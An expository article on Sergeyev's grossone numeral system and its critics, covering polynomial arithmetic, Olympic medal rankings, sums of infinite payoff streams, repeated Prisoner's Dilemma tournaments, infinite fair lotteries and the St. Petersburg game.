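He argues that ① is a particular number, the size of ℕ, rather than a variable, so ① − 1 and 3①² are particular numbers too, just as 25 and 78 are. He contrasts this with Inf, a web calculator by Ben Crowell and Mustafa Khafateh that uses an infinitesimal called d. Nobody can say which infinitesimal d is, or whether 1/d is a whole number.

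Gutman, Katz and colleagues (2016) reply in *The Mathematical Intelligencer Flunks the Olympics* that grossone numerals with finite exponents are just ordinary polynomials in one variable. Mathematicians worked out how to calculate with polynomials long ago, and software for it is common. Ordinary polynomials have whole-number exponents, but fractional exponents follow the same rules. Amodio and colleagues, who support Sergeyev's method, also write that operations on the numerals they use follow the rules for polynomials.

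Sergeyev is right that the coefficients are numerical, since the Infinity Computer rounds them. Polynomial software can also round its coefficients, so this doesn't set the Infinity Computer apart. The machine never uses a value for ①. It needs only the rules for combining powers and the rule that a higher power outweighs a lower one. If we replaced ① with x in every line of the calculations above and treated x as larger than any finite number, the results would be the same. None of them depends on ① being the size of ℕ or being even.

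Rounding can also cause errors when a coefficient multiplies ①. Suppose one total is 0.1① + 0.2① and another is 0.3① + 1,000,000. The second is larger by a million. But in standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a machine that stored its coefficients this way would compute the first total as larger by an infinite amount. A program that kept the coefficients as exact fractions would avoid the error.

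### Exponents that contain ①

Sergeyev also allows infinite and infinitesimal exponents, as in ①^① and ①^(1/①). These numerals go beyond ordinary polynomials, and they led to a mistake in his definition of an infinite number.

In a 2007 paper, Sergeyev defined infinite numbers as those whose numerals have at least one grosspower greater than zero. Gutman and Kutateladze point out that ①^(1/①) then counts as infinite, because its grosspower, 1/①, is greater than zero. But the number lies between 1 and 2. Similarly, 100^(1/100) is about 1.047, and 1,000,000^(1/1,000,000) is about 1.000014. Under this definition, ①^(1/①) − 1 also counts as infinite, although it is infinitesimal.

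Sergeyev later changed the definition in *Numerical computations and mathematical modelling with infinite and infinitesimal numbers* (2012) to require at least one positive grosspower that is finite or infinite, which excludes 1/①. *Numerical Asymptotic Results in Game Theory Using Sergeyev's Infinity Computing* (2018) uses the same wording. The change removes the error but leaves ①^(1/①) without a category, because its only exponent is positive, while finite numbers need a zero exponent and infinitesimals need negative ones.

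Comparing such numerals is harder than classifying them, because the one with the higher power of ① is not always larger. For example, ①^(1 + 1/①) has a higher exponent than 2①, but it equals ① × ①^(1/①), which is less than ① × 2. The infinitesimal difference between the exponents is too small here to outweigh the coefficient 2.

A computer therefore needs a general method for deciding whether two numerals are equal and, if not, which is larger. Even addition requires such a method, to recognise equal exponents. *On the theory of grossone* (Gutman and Kutateladze, 2008) examined the problem. In 2016, Gutman, Katz and colleagues wrote that no known algorithm could compare numerals in general, or even confirm that ①^(1/①) lies between 1 and 2. They noted that every published screenshot of Sergeyev's calculator shows only finite exponents, and concluded that a real grossone calculator does not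 exist. That conclusion is too strong for a program that works with finite exponents, but fair for the full system of numerals Sergeyev describes.

We can settle particular cases by hand. ℕ has ① single-member subsets, which are only some of its 2^① subsets, so ① < 2^① by Postulate 3. If roots work as they do for finite numbers, taking the ①th root of both sides gives ①^(1/①) < 2.

A general way to compare two grossone numerals is to replace ① with a variable x and ask which expression is larger once x is large enough. This is a question about growth rates, and in 1910 G. H. Hardy showed that it always has an answer for expressions built from x by arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. Past some point, either one expression stays larger or the two are always equal. Every grossone numeral turns into an expression of this kind. Computer algebra programs order such expressions when calculating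 limits, using methods from the 1990s. The difficult step is testing whether a complicated expression equals zero.

So the critics' objection probably has an answer, but that answer does not support Sergeyev's claim to calculate numerically. The method treats ① as a variable that grows without limit, which is symbolic calculation by his own definition. It also assumes that whatever holds for all large enough finite numbers holds for ①. The transfer principle would justify this for the hyperreal numbers, but the Infinite Unit Axiom does not include that principle.

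### Ranking countries by medals

Both sides tested their views on a simple problem, ranking countries by their Olympic medals. The International Olympic Committee's unofficial medal table ranks countries by gold medals, breaking ties by silver and then bronze. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Belarus (5 gold, 0 silver, 1 bronze) ranked above Austria (4, 8, 5). Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

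In *The Olympic Medals Ranks, lexicographic ordering and numerical infinities* (2015), Sergeyev looks for a formula that turns each country's medals into a single score with the same order. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 fail, because two gold medals score 200 while one gold and eleven silver score 210. Larger finite weights fail in the same way if a country can win enough silver medals. So he uses powers of ①:

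score = gold × ①² + silver × ① + bronze

Belarus scores 5①² + 1 and Austria 4①² + 8① + 5. The difference, ①² − 8① − 4, is positive, so Belarus is ahead, and no number of silver medals can make up for one gold.

Gutman, Katz and colleagues reply that ranking countries by medals does not require grossone. If we know a limit on the number of medals, a finite base such as a million is enough. Without a limit, fractions between 0 and 1 still work. They write a binary fraction with a 1 for each gold medal, then a 0, a 1 for each silver, another 0, and a 1 for each bronze. Belarus gets 0.11111001, which is about 0.973 in decimals, and Austria gets 0.1111011111111011111, about 0.969. The fractions first differ at the fifth digit, where Belarus has a 1 for its fifth gold medal and Austria has a 0. Austria's silver and bronze medals come after that 0, so they cannot change the order.

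In *Independence of the grossone-based infinity methodology from non-standard analysis*, Sergeyev calls his medal paper a divertissement but defends its formula. He objects that the critics' fractions give equal medals unequal weights, since a country's first gold medal adds 1/2 to its score and its second adds only 1/4. The critics had presented this as an advantage, because a first medal feels like a greater achievement than a second. Sergeyev replies that his formula had to give every gold medal the same weight, and that the critics had therefore solved a different problem.

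This reply is a good one, because if every gold medal adds one fixed real number and every silver medal adds another, enough silver medals outweigh a gold. If all medals of the same kind have the same weight and their number is unlimited, ranking one gold above any number of silvers therefore requires infinite weights, or something that does the same job. But the medal table requires only an order, and both formulas give the same one.

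His complaint about length is weaker. A country with 20 medals of each kind needs 62 binary digits, more than the 52 that a standard double-precision number stores. At the 2016 Summer Olympics, with 306 sets of medals, a country that won every medal would have needed 920. But the critics' other suggestion, a base of a million, avoids this problem, because the highest possible score in 2016 was about 3 × 10¹⁴, which fits exactly in double precision. The fractions are needed only if there is no limit on the number of medals, and then a score can become too long for any fixed amount of memory. Sergeyev's three coefficients can too, though only at much higher medal counts.

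He also points out that the fractions work only for whole numbers, whereas lexicographic problems often involve other quantities. For example, a company might minimise its costs and use pollution only to break ties. If both quantities can take any real value, no formula with real-number scores can reproduce the order, even with unequal weights. Each cost would need its own separate interval of scores, and each interval would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

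Grossone numbers have a practical use in linear programming, the search for the best plan under linear constraints. The standard simplex method can repeat the same steps endlessly when several choices tie, and one remedy is to break the ties lexicographically. De Cosmis and De Leone (2011), in *The use of Grossone in Mathematical Programming and Operations Research*, get the same choices by adding multiples of ①⁻¹, ①⁻² and so on to the constraints. Small real numbers can also break the ties, but it is hard to know how small they must be.

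With Sergeyev's formula, a computer compares the gold coefficients first, then silver, then bronze, as the Olympic table does without any formula. The advantage of his scores is that they can be added. Two countries with one gold medal each score ①² each and 2①² together, the same as one country with two golds. In the critics' system, the two countries score 0.5 each and 1 together, but one country with two golds scores 0.75.

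## Adding up endless payoff streams with grossone

The total of a payoff stream is a sum with one term per period, so Sergeyev's method for sums with infinitely many terms applies. We fix the number of periods at ①, find a formula for the total over n periods, and replace n with ①. To compare two streams, we subtract one total from the other.

### Fixing the number of periods

Sergeyev regards 1 + 1 + 1 + ... as an incomplete description, because the dots do not specify how many terms there are. A finite sum of ones also has no definite value until we know its length. Sergeyev gives the example of a sum of sevens and a sum of threes. With 3① sevens and 7① + 2 threes, the totals are 21① and 21① + 6, so the sum of threes is larger by 6, just as eight threes add up to more than three sevens. A fair comparison of two streams therefore has to give both the same number of periods.

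The obvious number of periods to add up is ①, the most terms that Sergeyev allows a sequence to have. A shorter horizon, such as ① − 1 or ①/2, leaves out some periods.

Mathematicians define an endless sum as the limit of its partial sums, which requires neither a last term nor a number of terms. The total over ① periods is a different quantity, and it can have a value when the limit does not exist. Someone might object that an ordinary endless sum already includes every term. Sergeyev replies that if ∞ were the number of all the terms, removing one would leave fewer, whereas ∞ − 1 = ∞. This reply misses the point because ∞ does not count terms in the ordinary definition.

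### Totals over ① periods

Over n periods, the payoff stream (1, 1, 1, ...) totals n and (2, 2, 2, ...) totals 2n. Replacing n with ① gives totals of ① and 2①, so the second total is larger by ①. The stream (0, 1, 1, ...) lacks the first payment, so it totals ① − 1. In ordinary arithmetic, all three totals are ∞.

Raising even one payoff in a stream also raises its total. The stream (2, 1, 1, ...) totals ① + 1, which is 1 more than the total of (1, 1, 1, ...), as Strong Pareto requires. The streams (5, 0, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 5, 1, 1, ...) each contain one 5, one 0 and ① − 2 ones, so they have the same total, ① + 3, as Finite Anonymity requires.

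We can add up the growing stream (1, 2, 3, ...) by pairing the first payoff with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. The pairs are 1 + ①, 2 + (① − 1), 3 + (① − 2), .... There are ①/2 pairs and each adds up to ① + 1, so the total is ①(① + 1)/2, or 0.5①² + 0.5①. With 100 in place of ①, the formula gives 5,050, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100.

The partial sums of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so the total is 0 over an even number of periods and 1 over an odd number. Divisibility makes ① even, so the total over ① periods is 0, and the stream is as good as one that never pays anything.

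With a discount factor of 0.99, the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) becomes (1, 0.99, 0.99², ...). Its total over n periods is S = 1 + 0.99 + ... + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying S by 0.99 removes the initial 1 and adds 0.99ⁿ at the end, so S − 0.99S = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which gives S = 100 − 100 × 0.99ⁿ. Over ① periods the total is 100 − 100 × 0.99^①, which is infinitesimally less than the ordinary total of 100.

Infinitesimal differences can break ties between payoff streams. In ordinary arithmetic, (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and (1, 0, 0, ...) both total 1. Over ① periods, the first stream totals 1 − 1/2^①, so the second is slightly better.

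Payoffs can also be infinitesimal. Suppose we want to divide 100 units equally among all periods. No real number works, because any positive real share adds up to an infinite total. A share of 100①⁻¹ in each of ① periods adds up to exactly 100.

All these calculations assume that a formula true for every finite n is also true for ①, which the Infinite Unit Axiom does not state.

### Finite values for infinite sums

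Mathematicians have other ways of assigning values to divergent sums. One is to average the partial sums, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − ... the value 1/2. Sergeyev objects that an average is not a sum. Srinivasa Ramanujan gave 1 + 2 + 3 + ... the value −1/12. These values are useful elsewhere in mathematics, but they would be a poor guide to payoffs, because someone who ranked streams by them would prefer receiving nothing to receiving 1, 2, 3, ....

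Sergeyev attributes such results to terms that the usual notation omits. Suppose x = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + .... Doubling x and adding 1 gives the same series, so 2x + 1 = x and x = −1. If the sum has n terms, doubling it and adding 1 also produces a final term, 2ⁿ, so 2x + 1 = x + 2ⁿ and x = 2ⁿ − 1. Over ① periods the total is 2^① − 1, which includes both the −1 and an infinite part, 2^①.

### Comparing two programmes

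Suppose programme A pays 5 in every odd period and nothing in even periods, while programme B pays 2 in every period plus a bonus of 100 in the first.

There are ①/2 odd periods, so A totals 5 × ①/2 = 2.5①. B totals 2① + 100. The difference is

A − B = 0.5① − 100

This is positive because ① is larger than 200, so A is better. A would still be better if B's bonus were larger, as long as it was finite. The two programmes would tie only if the bonus were ①/2.

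B is better over short horizons. After 100 periods it has paid 300 and A only 250. After 200 periods both have paid 500, and from period 201 on A stays ahead. The overtaking criterion therefore also ranks A above B, but grossone gives the size of A's lead as well.

### One period fewer, or one period later

The totals depend on the number of periods, so a horizon of ① − 1 gives different results.

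| Stream | Total over n periods | Over ① periods | Over ① − 1 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, ...) | n | ① | ① − 1 |
| (2, 2, 2, ...) | 2n | 2① | 2① − 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, ...) | n − 1 | ① − 1 | ① − 2 |
| (1, 2, 3, ...) | n(n + 1)/2 | 0.5①² + 0.5① | 0.5①² − 0.5① |
| (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) | 0 if n is even, 1 if odd | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) | −n/2 if n is even, (n + 1)/2 if odd | −①/2 | ①/2 |

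Stopping one period earlier changes each total by the payoff of the last period, which is 1 for (1, 1, 1, ...) but ① for (1, 2, 3, ...). The change is most serious for (1, −2, 3, −4, ...), whose total is infinitely negative over ① periods but infinitely positive over ① − 1. Sergeyev also calculates its total over ① + 1 terms as ①/2 + 1. He sees no difficulty in this, because finite sums also change with their length. But someone planning for ten years rather than nine has a reason for choosing ten. The description of an endless stream doesn't determine whether its last period is odd or even, so for some streams the choice of ① decides the ranking.

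Programme A still has a larger total than B if we leave out period ①. That period is even, so A loses nothing and B loses 2, and A's lead grows from 0.5① − 100 to 0.5① − 98.

Delaying a stream by one period has the same effect on its total as shortening its horizon by one period. If (1, 1, 1, ...) starts a period late, it becomes (0, 1, 1, ...), with every payoff moved to the next period. The payoff from period ① would move to period ① + 1, which does not exist, so it drops out like the guest in the last room of the hotel. The last column of the table therefore also gives the totals of the delayed streams. A delay lowers the total of (1, 1, 1, ...) by one unit and that of (1, 2, 3, ...) by an infinite amount. It raises the total of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) from 0 to 1, because the payoff that drops out is −1.

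Starting programme A one period late doesn't change its total, because the only payoff lost is the last one, which is 0. Starting two periods late lowers the total by 5, because the payment in period ① − 1 is also lost.

Letting a delayed programme run one period longer would avoid these losses but violate Strong Pareto. Sergeyev notes that a process of ① steps that starts from 2 instead of 1 ends at ① + 1. If we fix the number of payments rather than the periods we count, a stream of ones delayed by one period still has ① payments and the same total, so (0, 1, 1, ...) is as good as (1, 1, 1, ...). To satisfy Strong Pareto, we have to compare both streams over the same ① periods and accept that payments delayed past period ① are left out.

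### Changing the order of payoffs

The order of a finite list of payoffs does not affect its total, but the order of an endless list can. Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that the terms of some endless sums can be reordered to give any total.

Sergeyev holds that the order of the terms does not affect the sum once the number of terms is fixed. Take 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... and rearrange it as 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + .... Each group of three terms adds 1, so the new sum appears to grow without limit. But ① periods contain only ①/2 ones and ①/2 minus ones. Each group uses two ones, so the ones run out after ①/4 groups, when the total is ①/4. The remaining ①/4 terms are all −1 and bring the total back to 0.

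Adding up payoffs with grossone would let a rule satisfy Strong Pareto and also ignore every rearrangement of the payoffs. In ordinary mathematics these requirements conflict, because moving infinitely many payoffs turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into the better stream (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). With grossone, the old stream has ①/2 ones and the new one has ①/2 + 1, so no rearrangement of the ① periods can turn one into the other. The usual method moves each zero two periods later, but the zero in period ① can't move because there are no later periods.

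This works only if the finite-numbered periods cannot be rearranged by themselves. If they can, we can leave the infinite-numbered periods alone and apply the usual method to the others, as Gutman and Kutateladze do with the guests in the Gross Hotel. Every zero in a finite-numbered period can then be given a new position, and the old stream turns into the new one. Sergeyev would have to reject this rearrangement, just as he has to reject the instruction for guests in finite-numbered rooms to move up by one.

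### Repeated games

A repeated game also produces a payoff stream. Game theorists usually add up the payoffs if the game has finitely many rounds. If there are infinitely many rounds, they discount the payoffs to avoid infinite totals, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains.

Lorenzo Fiaschi and Marco Cococcioni, engineers at the University of Pisa, add up the payoffs of ① rounds instead. Their study, *Numerical Asymptotic Results in Game Theory Using Sergeyev's Infinity Computing*, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players independently choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff, and the cooperator gets the lowest. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

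Three players take part in a tournament. One always defects. Another plays grim trigger, cooperating until its opponent defects and then defecting forever. The third plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying its opponent's previous move. Each player meets each of the others n times.

In the study's numerical example, defecting against a cooperator pays 10, the cooperator gets −1, and mutual defection pays 4. Mutual cooperation pays R, which has to lie between 4 and 10. The defector gets 10 in its first round against each opponent and 4 in every later round, for a total of 8n + 12. The other two always cooperate with each other, and each gets −1 and then 4s from the defector. They total nR + 4n − 5 each. The defector's lead is

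17 − n(R − 4)

For any real R above 4, the defector's lead is gone after 17/(R − 4) rounds (17 rounds if R is 5), so with ordinary payoffs the defector cannot win in the long run. Fiaschi and Cococcioni therefore set R = 4 + 8.5①⁻¹, which makes the reward for cooperating infinitesimally larger than the payoff for mutual defection. Over ① rounds the extra amounts add up to 8.5. The defector finishes with 8① + 12 and the others with 8① + 3.5 each, and the defector is also ahead after every smaller number of rounds.

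Counting ① rounds does not by itself change the winner. With R = 5 and ① rounds, the defector gets 8① + 12 and the others get 9① − 5, so the cooperators win, as they do in ordinary analysis. Fiaschi and Cococcioni acknowledge that the obstacle lies mainly in which payoffs are allowed, not in the theory of limits. A finite tournament can give the defector the same margin of 8.5, since 100 rounds with R = 4.085 produce totals of 812 and 803.5. But with that R the defector no longer wins at 200 rounds, while an R with the infinitesimal term lets the defector win for any number of rounds up to ①.

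Fiaschi and Cococcioni also study players who cooperate with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous round. In their example, a government sets the payoffs for dealings between a state-owned company and a rival. It wants its company to finish ahead, but by less than 20, so that the favouritism is not too obvious. The company's average lead grows in every round by about 4 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. If the gap is a positive real number, however small, the lead eventually passes 20. Over ① rounds, the government can succeed by making the gap smaller than about 480①⁻¹. They prove more generally that if the lead has to stay finite over infinitely many rounds, at least one payoff must come from an infinitely small interval.

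The study wrongly gives the lead after 100 rounds in this example as about 2.6 × 10²⁹ times the gap. A player can gain no more than the gap on the other in one round, so the lead cannot exceed 100 times the gap. Multiplying out the study's own probabilities gives a lead of about 4 times the gap. The error does not affect the theorem, but it makes the permitted range of payoffs for 100 rounds far too narrow.

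### Later work on games

Most of the later papers use grossone to express the size of payoffs rather than the length of the game. Fiaschi and Cococcioni's *Non-Archimedean Game Theory* (2020) extends the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to payoffs that can be infinite, finite or infinitesimal. One example is losing one's life compared with losing money on stock options. The paper also allows infinitesimal probabilities of cooperation.

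Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini (2021), in *Non-Archimedean Zero-Sum Games*, study games played once, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In one experiment they give one player a fourth option in rock-paper-scissors. That player then has infinitely many equally good ways to mix the options, including playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Adding infinitesimal amounts to the payoffs breaks the tie, in the same way that ties are broken in the Olympic medal table. The new best mix is infinitely close to playing rock two fifths of the time, paper one fifth, the new option two fifths and scissors never, so an infinitesimal change in the payoffs leads to a finite change in behaviour.

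According to the 2018 study, non-standard analysis, the theory of hyperreal numbers, could also give a similar result for the tournament. Its argument for using grossone instead is that non-standard analysis is purely symbolic and so can't be used for numerical calculations. That argument has since weakened. In *Non-Standard Analysis Revisited* (2022), Benci, Cococcioni and Fiaschi present a simplified version of non-standard analysis and report that researchers have recently used it to solve practical problems numerically.

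### Is there a last round?

Game theorists treat a long game with a known end differently from an endless one. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has any reason to cooperate in it, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An endless game has no last round from which to start this reasoning, and players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect later.

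A game of ① rounds has a last round, number ①. Suppose two grim-trigger players face the payoffs above with R = 5. If they cooperate throughout, each gets 5①. A player who defects only in round ① gets 5(① − 1) + 10 = 5① + 5, which is 5 more, and no round follows in which the other player can punish the defection. In the ordinary endless game, a player who defects in any round gains 5 but loses 1 in every later round, so the gain is gone after five more rounds. Permanent cooperation is therefore stable in the endless game but not in the game of ① rounds.

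It is less clear whether the players would then defect in every round. Reasoning back from round ① goes through rounds ① − 1, ① − 2 and so on, and cannot reach round 1 in the finitely many steps that Postulate 1 allows people to carry out. But they need not carry out each step, just as they need not add ① payoffs one by one. For every finite n, rational players who know that there are n rounds defect in all of them. If whatever holds for every finite n also holds for ①, they defect in all ① rounds. The grossone totals depend on the same assumption, so it would be hard to accept the totals and reject this conclusion.

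Fiaschi and Cococcioni do not discuss the problem. They fix each player's strategy in advance, and a strategy can respond only to the previous round, so no player can treat round ① differently from any other. The last round affects the payoff totals but not how anyone plays.

The philosopher Davide Rizza is more interested in how such processes end. His *Numerical methods for infinite decision-making processes* (2019) uses grossone to evaluate the final features of complete sequences of decisions, which standard methods leave undetermined or make paradoxical. This approach suits a process that finishes, such as the switching of Thomson's lamp. It suits endless games less well, because game theorists often use them to model people who do not know when their dealings will end. Those people cannot plan to defect in the last round, but players who know that the game has ① rounds can.

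## Infinite lotteries and expected values

The expected value of a gamble with infinitely many outcomes is a sum with infinitely many terms. As with the total of a payoff stream, we can calculate it by finding a formula for n outcomes and replacing n with ①. Suppose a raffle has n tickets numbered 1 to n, each equally likely to win, and the prize is the number on the winning ticket. The expected prize is (1 + 2 + ... + n)/n = (n + 1)/2, which is 50.5 for 100 tickets and (① + 1)/2 for ① tickets.

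The method works only if there is a formula that depends only on properties of ① that the Infinite Unit Axiom determines. Suppose the raffle pays out only when the winning number begins with the digit 1. Of the numbers up to 999, 111 begin with 1, or one in nine. Of the numbers up to 1,999, 1,111 do, or just over five in nine. As n grows, the proportion of numbers up to n that begin with 1 keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9, depending on the first digits of n. The axiom makes ① a multiple of every finite number, so ① ends in zeros, but it does not determine the first digits of ①, so the chance of a payout has no definite value.

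### A fair lottery on the natural numbers

Standard probability theory cannot describe a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number. If each ticket has the same positive chance, however small, enough tickets together have a chance greater than 1. If each has a chance of 0, all the chances add up to 0, although some ticket must win. The second case relies on countable additivity, the rule that the chances of mutually exclusive events add up even when the list of events is endless. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected this rule, so that each ticket can have a chance of 0 and all of them together a chance of 1. But then a ticket that might win has the same chance as an impossible event.

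Calude and Dumitrescu (2020), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities Based on Grossone*, define the chance of a set of tickets as the size of the set divided by ①. Each ticket then has a positive chance of 1/①, and the ① tickets together have a chance of 1. The even-numbered tickets have a chance of (①/2)/① = 1/2. Rizza had already argued informally for this lottery in 2019.

Calude and Dumitrescu prove that every set of tickets has a probability, that the probabilities of two sets with no tickets in common add up, and that only the empty set has probability 0. The first result is weaker than it sounds because it follows from their assumption that every set has a size, and their axioms don't fix the size of the set of tickets whose numbers begin with 1.

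The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* describes an infinite lottery in which God draws the number and the winner receives eternal salvation. The philosophers Storrs McCall and David Armstrong asked which of two sets of tickets people would rather have. The first three rows below show the pairs of sets they offered. The columns compare the sets by cardinality, by long-run proportion of tickets, and with grossone.

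| Choice | Cardinality | Long-run proportion | Chance with grossone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets 1 to 100, or 101 to 1,000,000 | second larger | 0 and 0 | 100/① and 999,900/① |
| Even numbers, or multiples of 3 | equal | 1/2 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/3 |
| Multiples of 6, or multiples of 3 | equal | 1/6 and 1/3 | 1/6 and 1/3 |
| Odd numbers, or odd numbers above 1 | equal | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 − 1/① |

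Only the last column shows a difference in every row. But other infinite numbers give the same results. Harris (2026), in *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers*, uses the surreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal members, and writes ω for the size of ℕ. Harris considers sets that follow a repeating pattern, apart from finitely many exceptions, as all the sets in the table do. Four conditions are enough to fix their sizes:

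- A finite set has its ordinary number of members.
- The sizes of separate sets add up.
- The size of ℕ is ω.
- For every n, the n classes of numbers that go up in steps of n are equally large.

The last condition is Sergeyev's Divisibility. Anyone who accepts all four gets the last column of the table, with ω in place of ①.

Equal classes are an assumption in other theories too. In *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011), Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers also define the chance of a set as its size divided by the size of ℕ, using hyperreal numbers. They then have to ask whether some version of their theory makes odd and even tickets equally likely, whereas Sergeyev's axiom guarantees this.

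### Tickets with infinite numbers

The expected prize of (① + 1)/2 comes almost entirely from tickets with infinite numbers. For any finite n, the first n tickets contribute (1 + 2 + ... + n)/①, which is infinitesimal.

If every ticket had a finite number, every winner would want to swap the prize for a fresh draw, however large the winning number, because the draw would have an infinite expected value. With ① tickets, the expected value is (① + 1)/2, so a winner should swap only if the winning number is below that. This is true of half the tickets, just as in a raffle with 100 tickets.

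Calude and Dumitrescu's version is less clear about which tickets exist. They say that ℕ contains only finite numbers, but they also apply to ① a theorem that there are x numbers up to x, which gives ① tickets. By the same theorem, there are ①/2 numbers up to ①/2. Every finite number is below ①/2, so these are all the tickets, and the lottery has both ① and ①/2 of them. Sergeyev avoids this because his ℕ also contains infinite numbers.

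### Which infinitesimal is the right one?

According to *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), the philosopher Alexander Pruss objects that the choice of infinitesimal is arbitrary, because for any assignment of infinitesimal chances there is another with the same intuitive features but different infinitesimals.

We can construct another assignment of chances for this lottery by splitting each chance into the nearest real number and an infinitesimal remainder, then doubling the remainder. The chance of a single ticket rises from 1/① to 2/①. The chance of the odd numbers above 1 falls from 1/2 − 1/① to 1/2 − 2/①, while the chance of all the odd numbers stays at 1/2 and that of all the tickets stays at 1. The tickets still have equal chances, the chances of disjoint sets still add up, and no possible event has a chance of 0, so these requirements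 do not determine whether a ticket's chance is 1/① or 2/①.

The 2025 history replies, citing work by Emanuele Bottazzi and Mikhail Katz, that the altered chances are not "internal". Roughly, we cannot build them position by position from ordinary chances, the way we build hyperreal numbers from sequences of real numbers, so the transfer principle doesn't apply to them. A similar reply is simpler with grossone, because if each of the ① tickets has a chance of 2/①, the chances add up to 2 instead of 1.

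This reply is convincing if the number of tickets is given. But *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) contains a puzzle in which a lottery chooses one of infinitely many planets. If we number the planets 1, 2, 3, ..., there are ① of them and each has a chance of 1/①. If we number the same planets 2, 4, 6, ..., there are ①/2 of them and each has a chance of 2/①. Sergeyev could reply that the planets have a definite number, so only one numbering can be right, but nothing in the puzzle shows which.

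Calude and Dumitrescu reply to a different objection, by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Let p be each ticket's chance of winning, and suppose someone removes one ticket before the draw. Each remaining ticket's chance should rise to p/(1 − p). But the remaining tickets match the original ones one to one, so the new lottery seems just like the old one, and each ticket's chance should still be p. Both can be true only if p is 0.

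With grossone, the two lotteries are different. The old one has ① tickets, each with a chance p = 1/① of winning, and the new one has ① − 1 tickets, each with a chance of 1/(① − 1), which equals p/(1 − p). If the missing ticket is number 1 and we lower all the other numbers by 1, the tickets run from 1 to ① − 1 instead of from 1 to ①. In standard mathematics there is no last ticket, and the renumbered lottery is identical to the original. Whether the argument fails therefore depends on whether we accept Sergeyev's version of ℕ.

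Pruss also claims in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries* (2014) that infinitesimal chances are much too small for the tickets of such a lottery. The 2025 history calls this dubious.

### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, where a first head on toss n wins 2ⁿ units, each possible toss adds 1 to the expected value. If the game ends after at most k tosses and pays nothing when they all land tails, its expected value is k, and with a limit of ① tosses its expected value is ①.

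With grossone, variations of the game that have the same infinite expected value in ordinary arithmetic have different values. A half chance of playing is worth ①/2, the game with doubled prizes is worth 2①, and the original game plus one guaranteed unit is worth ① + 1.

These values rank gambles, but they do not explain how people behave. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play, although a player who values the game at ① should pay any finite price. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the usefulness of money grows with its logarithm. If a prize of 2ⁿ units has a usefulness of n, the expected usefulness of the game is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = 2, the same as that of a guaranteed 4 units. But the problem returns if the prizes are raised enough. A prize of 2 to the power 2ⁿ has a usefulness of 2ⁿ, so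 the expected usefulness is again 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., or ① over ① tosses.

Almost all of the game's value of ① comes from infinite toss numbers. For any finite n, the first n tosses contribute n, which is an infinitesimal share of ①. Half of the value comes from tosses after number ①/2, although the chance of getting that far is only 1/2^(①/2). The prizes for those tosses are infinite. In the original game every prize is finite, because the coin either lands heads after finitely many tosses or never does. The value of ① thus depends on prizes that the original game does not offer. Ord calls a similar difficulty with hyperreal sums "spillover".

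### Listing the prizes by size

The expected value also depends on how we list the outcomes. We can sum over the possible prizes 1, 2, 3, 4, ... instead of over the tosses, multiplying each prize by its chance. The prizes 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute 1 each, and the other numbers contribute nothing, because the game never pays them. Up to a prize of 100, the total is 6, from the prizes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Up to a prize of n, it is log₂ n, rounded down. Up to a prize of ①, the game is worth ⌊log₂ ①⌋ instead of ①.

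Ord gets both results with hyperreal numbers. Summing toss by toss gives ω, and summing by prize size, the method Ord uses, gives ⌊log₂ ω⌋. The totals differ because a sum over ① tosses includes prizes up to 2^①, while a sum over prizes up to ① stops after about log₂ ① tosses.

The choice of how to list outcomes can reverse a ranking. Compare the St. Petersburg game with a one-in-a-million chance of the payoff stream (1, 1, 1, ...), which is worth ①/1,000,000. If we list the game's outcomes by toss, the game is a million times better. If we list them by prize size, the game is worth only log₂ ①, which is smaller than any fixed fraction of ①, so the chance of the stream is infinitely better. Sergeyev could argue for counting tosses because no step-by-step process has more than ① steps, so the coin can be tossed at most ① times. But this maximum does not show that a game with no stated limit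 on its length should be allowed exactly ① tosses.

Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that people with the preferences behind the paradox cannot assign the game any value that an outcome could have. So if a stream worth ① is a possible outcome, the game can't be worth ①. This is easy to understand when all prizes are finite, because the game is then better than every prize it can pay. In the grossone version, anyone who wins after more than log₂ ① tosses receives more than ①. The game is therefore worth less than some of its prizes, as an ordinary raffle is, but only because the extra prizes make it a different game.

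### Rizza's method for infinite processes

Rizza treats puzzling infinite decision processes as one class of problems and approaches them all the same way, by giving each process a definite number of steps and calculating what happens at the last one. *Supertasks and Numeral Systems* applies this technique to a physical example. A supertask is an infinite sequence of steps completed in a finite time, such as the switching of Thomson's lamp.

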